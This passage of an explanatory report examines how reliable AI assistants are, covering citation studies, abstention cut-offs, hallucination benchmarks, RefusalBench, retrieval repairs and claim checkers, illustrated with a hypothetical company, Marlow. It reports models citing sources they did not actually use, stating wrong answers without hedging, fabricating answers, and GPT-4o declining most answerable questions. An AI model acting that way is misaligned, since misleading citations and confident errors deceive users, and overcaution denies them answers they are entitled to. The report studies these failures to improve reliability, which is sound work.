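| Xu and colleagues | Single facts | All pages cited in the overview | 11.0% unsupported |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Single facts | Short extracts from cited pages | 14% to 26% unsupported |
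| Agnoli and colleagues | Statements with a citation | Pages cited for that statement | About 43% unsupported |
| EBU and BBC | Whole answers | Journalists' reading of the answer and its sources | 31% with a significant sourcing issue |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole answers | Sources cited in the answer | 50% to 90% not fully supported |
| CJR | Attempts to identify an article | The article the excerpt came from | Over 60% wrong |

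The failure rate depends heavily on whether facts or whole overviews are counted. In the overviews that Xu and colleagues could check, 11% of facts were unsupported, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported fact. The second figure is higher because an overview can contain many facts, any of which may be unsupported. If the failures were independent, only about a quarter of overviews with 12 facts would have no unsupported facts. In fact, 42% of all the overviews had none, partly because some contain fewer than 12 facts and probably also because failures tend to occur together.

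The results also depend on who or what judges the citations. HallOumi and the human coders differed by 13 percentage points on the same 100 statements, which is more than the difference between Perplexity and Qwen Chat in the study by Vykopal and colleagues. The task in the news study was different again, because journalists could rate an answer with a small sourcing flaw as having "some issues", and the 31% includes only answers with significant sourcing issues.

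CJR's test is the furthest from ordinary use. Its researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returns the original article in the first three results, then asked the tools to identify that article. A tool could fail this test and still cite good pages when someone asks about the news.

Repeating the same test is a better way to see whether assistants have improved. When the BBC repeated its own part of the news study, the share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. In Oumi's repeat, accuracy improved but citation support got worse.

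The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's report on an EBU event in July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gave the figures from October 2025. There had probably been no new round by then, so the 45% figure describes assistants that are now well over a year old.

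### Whether the model used the source

All these tests check whether a source supports a claim, not whether the model relied on that source. Wallat and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model cites a document because it fits an answer the model was already likely to give. In their experiment, the model had not relied on the cited document in up to 57% of citations.

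Marlow could check for this by changing "14 weeks" to "16 weeks" in a test copy of section 7.3 and asking again about adoption leave. If the assistant answers 16, it has used the text. If it still answers 14 and cites section 7.3, the figure came from somewhere else.

Lai and Huang made a similar change in their experiments with false news passages, though they weren't studying citations. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer far more often for events after its training data ended, which suggests that a model depends more on a source when it doesn't already know the answer. If so, citations to sources the model didn't use should be more common in answers about well-known subjects than in answers about a private handbook.

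Agnoli and colleagues' study of health overviews offers weaker evidence. They had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between the grades and how well the citations supported the statements. Overviews without sources scored about the same as those with sources (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness).

One explanation is that Gemini writes mostly from memory and finds citations afterwards. But the researchers point out that the cited pages may themselves be outdated or differ from what physicians advise. The grading may also obscure a connection, because 89% of the points lost for accuracy were for omissions, and a citation can't support a statement that isn't there. Separating these explanations would require asking Gemini the same questions without retrieval and comparing the answers.

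A reader who checks the source seems to need only a passage that supports the claim, not a record of how the model reached it. A lawyer who remembers a rule and then looks up the section that states it has done nothing wrong, and the client can rely on that section. In the same way, an employee who opens section 7.3 and reads "14 weeks" has good evidence, whether the model read that section before or after it produced the answer.

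But Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely compare an overview with its sources and trust an answer more when it has citations. These readers treat the citation as a sign that the assistant looked something up. If the model added the link only after writing the answer, they are trusting its memory without knowing it.

Looking for sources after forming an answer can also hide disagreement between them. Suppose the search returns three pages that give 14 weeks and two newer ones that give ten. A model already inclined to answer 14 can cite any of the first three, and the citation will support the claim. An employee who opens the link will see 14 weeks on the page but won't learn from it that two newer pages give ten.

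The people who maintain an assistant also need to know which source it used for an answer. Suppose Marlow's assistant tells an employee that adoption leave is 12 weeks and cites section 7.3, which gives 14. If the model took the figure from an old staff newsletter, the personnel department could rewrite section 7.3 several times without correcting the answer.

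## When to answer and when to abstain

An assistant can answer a question or say that it doesn't know. If it answers every question, it will get some wrong, but if it answers only when it is almost certain, it will withhold some correct answers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other.

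### Ten answers and two cut-offs

Suppose Marlow's personnel department asks its assistant ten questions and has it rate its confidence in each answer. Staff check the answers and sort them by confidence.

| Subject of the question | Stated confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Payday | 98% | Right |
| Annual holiday | 97% | Right |
| Office hours | 96% | Right |
| Mileage rate | 95% | Right |
| Adoption leave | 93% | Right |
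| Overtime rate | 91% | Wrong |
| Notice period | 88% | Right |
| Sick pay | 85% | Right |
| Parking permits | 80% | Wrong |
| Pension contributions | 70% | Wrong |

The department could have software pass on only the answers above a cut-off and replace the others with "I don't know".

| Cut-off | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 100% | 70% |
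| 84% | 7 | 1 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 92% | 5 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

The lower cut-off removes two errors and no correct answers. The higher one also removes the error about overtime, but it turns the correct answers about notice and sick pay into false abstentions.

The assistant's percentages are badly calibrated. They average 89%, but only 70% of the answers are right. The cut-offs still work because most of the errors are near the bottom of the list. If the assistant had stated half of each percentage, cut-offs of 42% and 46% would have selected the same answers. An assistant that stated 70% every time would be perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, but any cut-off would select either all of its answers or none.

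Accurate percentages would still save the department some work. If answers marked 92% were right 92% of the time, staff could choose a cut-off by deciding how many errors they can accept. With inflated percentages, they have to find the cut-off by testing, and ten questions are far too few. An assistant that is right only 55% of the time would get five out of five answers right about one time in 20.

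The best cut-off depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues propose a kind of scoring that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty for a wrong one. Under this scoring, the lower cut-off gets seven points minus one penalty and the higher cut-off gets five, so the lower one is better if the penalty is less than two points. For someone looking up the year a film came out, the penalty might be one point, which makes the lower cut-off better by six points to five. For a nurse checking a drug dose, the penalty might be nine points, which makes the higher cut-off better by five points to minus two.

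Abstaining can also do harm, for example if the nurse has nowhere else to look. A company that runs a medical assistant can at least set its cut-off for medical questions, but a general assistant gets both kinds of question in the same chat window.

### How often models guess without documents

At Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) created *AA-Omniscience* to test how well models distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no documents or search tools, so the test covers only knowledge stored in their parameters. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

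Another model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and withheld answers, then

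accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index takes off one point for each wrong answer, so on average a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that never answered would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, a group that also includes questions it abstained on or answered only partly correctly. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. As a model learns more, the group shrinks, so the rate can stay high even when errors are rare.

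The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), was released in October. It leaves out questions that had become too easy and calls the index the Net Score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% accuracy and a Net Score of 67. The difference between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave no answer or a partly right one to about 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, give or take six points for rounding.

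Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly. The three highest Net Scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different reasoning settings, and the lowest of the three is 64. The Gemini models therefore scored no higher than 64, which means their accuracy is at most about 66%.

The table converts the results for these and some earlier models into shares of all questions.

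| Model | Test version | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Withheld or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | 26% | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Original | 81% | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 73% | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | About 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 1.1 | 4% | At most 66% | At most 4% | At least 32% |

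Fable 5.1 had nearly three times the hallucination rate of Haiku 4.5, but it gave about the same share of wrong answers and four times as many correct ones. The lowest hallucination rate on the original version of the test was 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can't store many facts, so it must have abstained on most of the questions.

The choice of cut-off affects how Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 compare. Fable gives more correct answers, but it answers wrongly on over half of the questions it can't get right, while Gemini nearly always abstains on such questions. With a penalty of one point per error, Fable scores higher. With a penalty of nine, Fable would score about −29, worse than a model that answered nothing, and Gemini would score above zero as long as its accuracy was at least 29%. Fable might abstain more if the instructions stated such a penalty, so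 this calculation can't show which model would be better for a hospital.

An update can also change how readily a model guesses. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points as a share of all questions, so the index stayed the same.

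Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 44 on the original version, one point more than Fable 5.1. A score of 44 could come from 72% correct and 28% wrong answers, or from 44% correct and none wrong. Anyone choosing a model therefore needs the shares of correct and wrong answers as well as the index.

The same models would find many of the answers they lack if they could search, so these error rates don't carry over to a question-answering assistant with search. But Jackson and colleagues argue that it still helps if a model recognises what it doesn't know, because one that is confidently wrong may not search at all. They suggest that small models with low hallucination rates, such as Haiku 4.5, may suit systems that send questions on to other tools.

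### Whether the wording gives a guess away

People using a chat window normally see no confidence score, so they can judge an answer only by its wording. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested in May 2026 whether the wording helps. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form ("Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?") and again with the name left out ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). The models had no access to documents or search.

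Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Most of these were plain statements, though some included a milder qualifier such as "likely". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used a word like "definitely". Most of the wrong answers had the same tone as the models' correct answers.

Hedging gave some indication that an answer was wrong, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. The published percentages imply that ignoring every hedged answer would have discarded about 17% of the answers and raised selective accuracy from 56% to 60%. If all the discarded answers had been wrong, it would have risen to 67%.

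Sadi and colleagues summarise this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more cautiously than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The models' wording scored 0.56.

Leaving out the name made little difference to how the models worded their answers. They asked for the missing detail or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest, although nobody could know which chief was meant. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. They mentioned the missing detail or said what they had assumed in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

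Asking for the missing detail is often better than answering or abstaining. If a driver asks how long "the leave" is, Marlow's assistant could reply, "Do you mean adoption leave or sick leave?" A test that counts only right answers would mark that reply as a failure. The two people who graded the answers for Sadi and colleagues wrongly labelled many requests for clarification as incorrect, and the team later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

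The study probably makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Half of the questions were deliberately incomplete, and 14 of the others referred to a list of options the models never received. The team also set reasoning to its lowest level or turned it off, and asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. It tested no commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

### When the documents have a defect

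An assistant with documents can judge whether the text supports an answer, as well as how confident it is. In *RefusalBench* (October 2025), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues tested more than 30 models on whether they could judge this support. They started with questions that leading models could answer from the text, then had models introduce one of six kinds of defect into the question or the text.

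| Defect | What it might look like at Marlow |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The employee asks about "the depot manager", and there are two depots |
| Contradiction | One page gives 14 weeks of adoption leave and another gives ten |
| Missing information | The page on adoption leave does not give its length |
| False premise | The employee asks about leave at the Paris office, and Marlow has no office there |
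| Wrong level of detail | The employee asks for drivers' average pay, and the files give two drivers' salaries |
| Request for an opinion | The employee asks which depot is nicer, and the files give only their floor areas |

Each defect was slight, moderate or severe. A question with a slight defect was still answerable, so a model that declined to answer it was too cautious. If the defect was moderate or severe, the model was supposed to abstain and name the type of defect.

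When models had a single passage, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score for abstaining correctly, at 73.0%. When they had several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%, and Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. These scores count an abstention as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. A model that abstains but calls a contradiction "missing information" is marked wrong, even though it didn't give the user a wrong answer. The share of questions that models answered when they should have abstained is therefore smaller than these scores suggest.

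When given a single passage, GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the cases that required it, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable questions. Its low rate of missed abstentions came mostly from general caution. The answerable questions all contained a slight defect, though, so GPT-4o may decline ordinary questions much less often.

Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The models gave the highest level of confidence for more than 73% of their replies, although only 40% to 69% were correct. Their stated confidence was poorly calibrated, and it also can't be used to rank the replies that share the top level, so even the strictest cut-off would accept all of them.

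*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on questions from real company systems, in areas such as energy, law and medicine. The researchers work at China Mobile, a Chinese telecoms company. They published the test in August 2026, but most of the models date from 2025. In 227 of the 983 cases, the retrieved documents were on the right subject but didn't contain enough to answer the question.

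Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these cases but correctly declined only 42.7% of them. Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6%. Miao and colleagues treat all the other replies as fabrication, but had no reference answers to check them against, so the models may have answered some correctly from memory.

Models did much better in the radiology test by Sinha and McDonald, where they answered at most 26% of the unanswerable questions. The instructions may explain part of the gap, because Sinha and McDonald told every model to mark such questions. In *EnterpriseRAG*, the instructions could require a particular tone, figures in a table and cited sources, but only some cases included instructions for missing information.

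Even where the instructions covered missing information, they made a statistically significant difference to abstention in only two of the 13 models. By contrast, a single sentence of instruction in Mohammadi's study stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from filling gaps. The instruction may have worked better there partly because the model had few others to follow. In another part of *EnterpriseRAG*, no model followed all of its instructions in more than 26.8% of replies. Miao and colleagues also used different questions with and without the instruction, so a difference in difficulty may have hidden some of the effect.

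The two studies found different results on whether reasoning helps. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason and found no improvement. Miao and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B correctly declined to answer 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version. Those two versions were also trained differently, which may matter more than the reasoning itself.

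### Combining confidence with a check of the text

In their 2024 study, Joren and colleagues used both a model's confidence and the sufficiency of the text to decide when the model should answer, because neither is a good enough guide by itself.

Their method leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged and adds a separate step that decides whether to show each answer:

1. The model answers the question and estimates the chance that it is right.
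2. A smaller model reads the retrieved text and labels it sufficient or insufficient.
3. A formula combines the estimate and the label into one score.
4. Software shows the answer if the score is above a cut-off, and otherwise abstains.

Joren and colleagues estimated the models' confidence in two ways. For open-weight models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge five times whether an answer was correct. This would have been too expensive with commercial models, so they prompted those for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and kept the more likely one.

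The formula is a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones in a set of examples. It can be written as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁ · confidence + w₂ · sufficiency))

where sufficiency is 1 or 0. Suppose the weights come out as −2, 4 and 1.5. An answer with 95% confidence and insufficient text gets a score of 0.86. An answer with 80% confidence and sufficient text gets 0.94, so it now ranks higher. With a cut-off of 0.9, the assistant would show only the answer that had sufficient text behind it.

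The label improved the ranking in most of the tests. On HotpotQA, it raised the selective accuracy of Gemma 2 27B by more than ten percentage points over confidence alone when the cut-off was strict. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than five points on the same questions when it answered about 70% of them. For Gemma on Musique, however, the label's weight in the regression was zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and its own confidence already identified most of the predictable errors.

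The team also tried training models to abstain by replacing some of the answers in their training examples with "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. The separate step lets a company change the cut-off without retraining the model, for example to be stricter about medicine than about creative writing.

The method has two weaknesses that would matter at Marlow. The smaller model reads the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any one piece is. If the rule on adoption leave is in one piece and the rule on probation is in another, the model may label both pieces insufficient, though together they answer the question. The model would also label the old edition of the handbook sufficient, since false text can be sufficient, and this would move a wrong answer up the ranking.

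### Training for four situations

Another approach is to train the model to reply differently in different situations. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) describes one such method. It uses the same four knowledge states as Zhou and colleagues, whose training comparison showed how easily a model can become too cautious or not cautious enough.

Shin and colleagues tested a model's knowledge much as Zhou and colleagues did, and used GPT-4o to check whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. For each situation, they then chose one reply to train the model to prefer and others to train it to avoid.

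| Situation | Preferred reply | Replies to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer and the passages contain it | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| The model knows the answer but the passages lack it | The correct answer | Wrong answers taken from the passages; "I don't know" |
| The model does not know the answer but the passages contain it | The correct answer | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; "I don't know" |
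| Neither has the answer | "I don't know" | Any answer, even the correct one |

The last row treats even a correct answer as a mistake, because the model could only have reached it by luck.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the ones to avoid. Shin and colleagues added two small estimators that predict which of the four situations applies, one from the question and the passages and the other from the question alone.

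An ordinary estimator would give four probabilities that add up to 1. If it gave 25% to each situation, nobody could tell whether the evidence was evenly balanced or there was no evidence at all. The estimators in *ERA* keep these cases apart by giving each situation an amount of evidence, eₖ, and converting it into a share of belief, bₖ, with a remainder, u, for uncertainty:

bₖ = eₖ / S and u = 4 / S, where S = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + 4

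If every situation has four units of evidence, S is 20, each share of belief is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.2. If none has any evidence, the uncertainty is 1.

The software then measures how far the two estimators disagree about whether the passages support an answer. Suppose the estimator that sees only the question puts 0.1 on "supported" and 0.6 on "unsupported", while the one that also sees the passages puts 0.8 on "supported" and 0.1 on "unsupported". The conflict between them is

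κ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.49

Training gives more weight to examples with more conflict, provided that the estimator given the passages is fairly certain. Here its uncertainty is 0.1, so at a sensitivity setting of 1 the example's weight is 1 + 0.49 × 0.9, or about 1.44. If the estimator's uncertainty were close to 1, the weight would stay near 1, which keeps the model from learning too much from unclear passages.

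Shin and colleagues compared *ERA* with DTA, an earlier method that also trains on the four situations but weights every example equally. They used two small models and three sets of general knowledge questions. The coverage figures below are approximate and calculated from their published scores.

| Model and training | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
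| Qwen3-8B, DTA | 76% | 41.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ERA | 84% | 53.2% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | 64% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 56% | 68.0% | 75.9% |

Selective accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points in both models. Llama achieved this partly by answering fewer questions. Qwen answered more questions and got a larger share of them right, but it declined fewer of the questions it had no means of answering. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted from one model's results whether the same training would make the other more or less cautious.

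The researchers also tested Qwen on news events from 2010 to 2025 to see whether the training had taught general caution or just a habit of declining certain questions. *ERA* roughly doubled DTA's combined score for answering correctly, and DTA declined too many answerable questions. This is encouraging, but both models have only eight billion parameters, and about a third of the answers were wrong even in the best result. Nobody knows yet whether the method would improve a leading model that already abstains well.

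Marlow needs its assistant to answer only from the company's files, so it would also have to make "I don't know" the preferred reply in the second situation.

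## How to make answers more reliable

A confidence cut-off can stop an assistant from showing a wrong answer, but it can't supply the right one. Correcting the answer requires fixing the underlying fault, and the same wrong answer can come from faults in several parts of the system. If Marlow's assistant wrongly replies that the files contain no figure for adoption leave, a better search engine will help only if the search caused the error.

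### Tracing one wrong answer

In October 2025, Leung and colleagues published a list of 16 types of error, grouped by the stage that causes them. The table gives one of their examples for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The passage explaining why the Philippines has so many typhoons referred only to "the country", so the search missed it | Split at sentences or sections, and let passages overlap |
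| Retrieval | A question named two companies, and all the top passages were about one of them | Search for each company separately |
| Reranking | The search found a defendant's prison sentence, but the reranker put that passage below the cut-off | Pass on more passages, or train the reranker on similar documents |
| Generation | The passages did not mention fundraising, and the assistant answered that the company had raised no money | Give clearer instructions on abstaining, or check answers before showing them |

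Their method for finding the stage works backwards from the answer. At Marlow, it would go like this:

1. Look at the passages the model received. If they contain the 14-week rule, the fault is in generation.
2. If they don't, look at the search results before reranking. If the rule is there, the reranker dropped it.
3. If it isn't, find the passage in the index that holds the rule. If it lacks the words that connect it to the question, such as "adoption", the splitting cut them off.
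4. If the passage makes sense on its own, the search should have found it and didn't.

Staff can do this only if the software keeps the search results and passages behind each answer. They should also open the original file, because Leung and colleagues do not cover faults in the documents themselves. In *Beyond Alternative Text*, Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026) used a large model to turn scientific papers into searchable descriptions and data for smaller models. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer warn that the large model may record a value wrongly during this initial step. Checking that the stored files agree won't reveal the error, because every file can contain it.

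Leung and colleagues also automated the tracing. On 377 wrong answers, the software's label for the stage that failed matched the human label 57.8% of the time. Of the 122 errors the software attributed to generation, people agreed on only 62 and attributed 40 others to retrieval. A company that trusted these labels might rewrite the model's instructions when it should be fixing the search.

The labels were still good enough to guide some useful fixes. The researchers split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, retrieved more passages and gave more of them to the model. The share of the 3,108 questions answered correctly rose from 73.3% to 82.8%.

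| Stage blamed by the software | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |

These repairs did not address generation, and errors at that stage rose slightly. Some questions that used to fail at the search stage probably now reached the model with the right text but failed there instead. Errors labelled as fabrication rose from 34 to 53, but the software's labels for specific error types matched human labels only 40.3% of the time, so this increase may not be real.

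### Combining searches and reranking the results

*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) compared ten search methods on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. The table shows how often six of the methods put the right document in the top five results.

| Search method | Right document in the top five |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 58.7% |
| Keywords | 64.4% |
| Both, with a second search if the results look poor | 65.8% |
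| Both | 69.5% |
| Both, with a short summary added to each document | 71.7% |
| Both, then reranked | 81.6% |

Keywords beat embeddings here, probably because the questions contained company names and years that also appeared in the documents. Combining the two did better than either. The researchers merged the lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document the score

1/(60 + rank in the keyword list) + 1/(60 + rank in the embedding list)

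A document that ranks third and eighth gets 1/63 + 1/68, or about 0.031. One that ranks first and 50th gets 1/61 + 1/110, or about 0.025, so it ranks lower. This is usually sensible, because two moderately good matches are better evidence than one. But if Marlow's section 7.3 ranks first on embeddings and 50th on keywords because it uses different words from the question, merging the rankings moves the right passage down.

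In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) measured how often merging search results ranks relevant documents lower than embedding search alone. With their main embedding model, the best merging method beat embedding search on average in all seven collections they tested, but it still ranked relevant documents lower on 8% to 21% of the queries. Reciprocal rank fusion did more harm than the best method where embedding search was clearly the stronger search. The harm was mostly to the order of the results, so it should matter less to an assistant that passes on 20 passages than to one that passes on three.

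Reranking gave the largest gain in the tests by Akarsu and colleagues. The reranker read the question together with each of the top 50 documents, then kept the best ten. It took about an hour to process the whole test. In a separate comparison, giving it 100 documents instead of 50 raised the share of correct documents in the top five from 82.6% to 88.8%.

With only 20 documents, the share fell to 45.8%, far below the result without reranking. The researchers attribute this to the right document often being missing from those 20, but in their results the combined search included it 87.7% of the time. Something else must have gone wrong, so a company should test its own reranker before relying on it.

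A better search doesn't guarantee a much better answer. GPT-5.4 answered 34.6% of the questions correctly with the top five documents from the combined search, and 40.3% when it received the right document. Even a perfect search would have added less than six percentage points. The scoring may partly explain why the second figure is so low, since models in the original study of these questions got 72% to 79% with the right document.

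### Adding context to each passage

Section 7.3 of Marlow's handbook continues in a second passage, which begins "This applies only after 26 weeks of service" and never mentions adoption. Before computing the passage's embedding, the software could add the line "Staff handbook > Family leave > Adoption leave" to the start of it. A search for adoption leave would then be more likely to find this condition as well as the rule.

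The line can come from the document's own headings, or a model can write a short description of where the passage fits. Anthropic reported in 2024 that model-written descriptions cut failed searches by 35% to 49%, but Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) point out in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval* that this was Anthropic's own test. Adding any text changes a passage's embedding, so they used headings in the same format from unrelated documents as a placebo.

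Each method's score, from 0 to 1, reflects how much of the evidence the top ten passages covered and how high that evidence ranked. Real headings beat the placebo by 0.010 on Wikipedia articles and 0.016 on research papers, so the content of the headings helps a little. Splitting documents at section boundaries helped two to four times as much as adding the headings. Fixed-length passages with model-written descriptions scored lower than passages split at section boundaries with nothing added.

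Akarsu and colleagues did find a gain of about two points from model-written summaries, but they indexed each document whole, so the gain did not come from fixing problems caused by splitting. Another method uses the surrounding text when computing each passage's embedding. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that this method generally improves searches across a collection, with smaller and sometimes mixed gains when the passages already follow the document's structure.

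Using existing headings is also cheaper than having a model describe each passage. According to *ConTra* (2026), large models are slow and expensive to run on every passage, while smaller ones often write wordy or imprecise descriptions. A staff handbook already has headings, and ordinary software can copy them.

### Searching again before reporting nothing

In Akarsu and colleagues' test, a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled each of the top five documents relevant, ambiguous or irrelevant. If it found none relevant, it rewrote the query and the software ran a second search. The system then kept whichever set of results looked better.

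The system searched again on 63% of the questions, although the first search had missed the right document on only about 31%. At least half of the repeat searches were therefore unnecessary. The final results were also worse than those of the first search alone, so the system must sometimes have replaced good results with bad ones. Keeping both sets of results would avoid this but make the input longer.

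Repeat searches have done better elsewhere. In Liu and colleagues' test on government questions, allowing up to three rounds of searching raised the score by ten points. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), a study of an assistant for a scientific facility, the system that searched again found more relevant material than the others in both its top five and top ten results, though its lead in the top ten could be due to chance.

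An assistant also has to know when to stop. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures:

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

Here p is the chance that the files contain the information, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. Suppose the handbook contains the answers to 90% of questions and each search finds 80% of those answers.

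| Failed searches so far | Chance that the answer is missing | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 72% |
| 1 | 36% | 51% |
| 2 | 74% | 21% |
| 3 | 93% | 5% |

A second search is worth running, and usually a third, provided each one tries something different, such as a synonym or the handbook's contents page.

The final reply should then reflect what happened in each lookup. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that software label each lookup as successful, empty, failed or out of date. An empty result counts as proof of absence only if the source is known to be complete. If required evidence is missing, the assistant must decline to answer or pass the question to a person, and say what is missing. At Marlow, it might reply: "I searched the handbook for 'adoption leave', 'adopting a child' and 'family leave' and found no figure. I could not open the benefits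 summary." The employee would then know to ask for the benefits summary.

### Tying claims to quotations

Software can check a quotation without relying on a model's judgement:

1. The model writes each claim with the exact sentence it relies on.
2. Ordinary software looks for that sentence in the document.
3. If the sentence isn't there, the software removes the claim or sends it back to the model.
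4. The user sees the quotation beside the claim.

Anthropic's citation feature avoids the second step by having software copy the sentence from the document. Quoting can also help a model find the answer, as it did for the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models that Banerjee and colleagues tested on long book extracts.

A matching quotation shows only that the words are in the document. An answer that quotes the 14-week rule but omits its exception for new staff would pass this check, and so would one that quotes the old edition of the handbook. The check also can't confirm a "not found" reply, because no quotation can show that the handbook leaves something out.

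### Checking each claim

A claim checker is a model that splits a draft answer into single claims and decides whether the evidence passages support each one. Software then shows the draft, removes the unsupported claims or asks for a new draft. Splitting the draft can change what a claim means. If the checker shortens "You get 14 weeks after 26 weeks of service" to "You get 14 weeks", it checks a different claim from the one the employee reads.

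Suppose Marlow's assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are right. The checker stops 80% of the wrong drafts and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. It therefore stops 80 wrong drafts and 45 right ones, which leaves 855 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

coverage = 875/1,000 = 87.5%

selective accuracy = 855/875 ≈ 97.7%

The employees get 80 fewer wrong answers and 45 fewer right ones. The checker is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about 0.56 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If 990 of the drafts had been right, the same checker would have stopped about 50 right drafts to catch eight wrong ones. A checker therefore becomes harder to justify as the assistant improves, unless wrong answers do great harm.

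These figures also assume that the checker can catch any kind of error. If half of the wrong drafts come from the old handbook, a checker that reads the same page will approve all 50 of them. It will still stop 80% of the other 50.

| Arrangement | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90.0% |
| One checker, no shared errors | 855 | 20 | 87.5% | 97.7% |
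| Two checkers, no shared errors | 812 | 4 | 81.6% | 99.5% |
| One checker, half the errors shared | 855 | 60 | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| Two checkers, half the errors shared | 812 | 52 | 86.4% | 94.0% |

With shared errors, a second checker stops another 43 right answers and catches only eight more wrong ones. Coverage also looks better than before because the checker lets more errors through, so someone who tracked only how often it stopped a draft could mistake this for an improvement.

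Checking answers with a different model may help if the errors come from the first model's memory or reasoning. It won't help if both models read the same outdated page. In that case, the checker needs another source, such as the payroll system or its own search.

### How well models judge claims

RAND, an American research organisation, tested models on work much like a checker's in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The models sorted claims about research reports into six categories, which allowed for claims that were partly inaccurate, unsupported, or true only by inference. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

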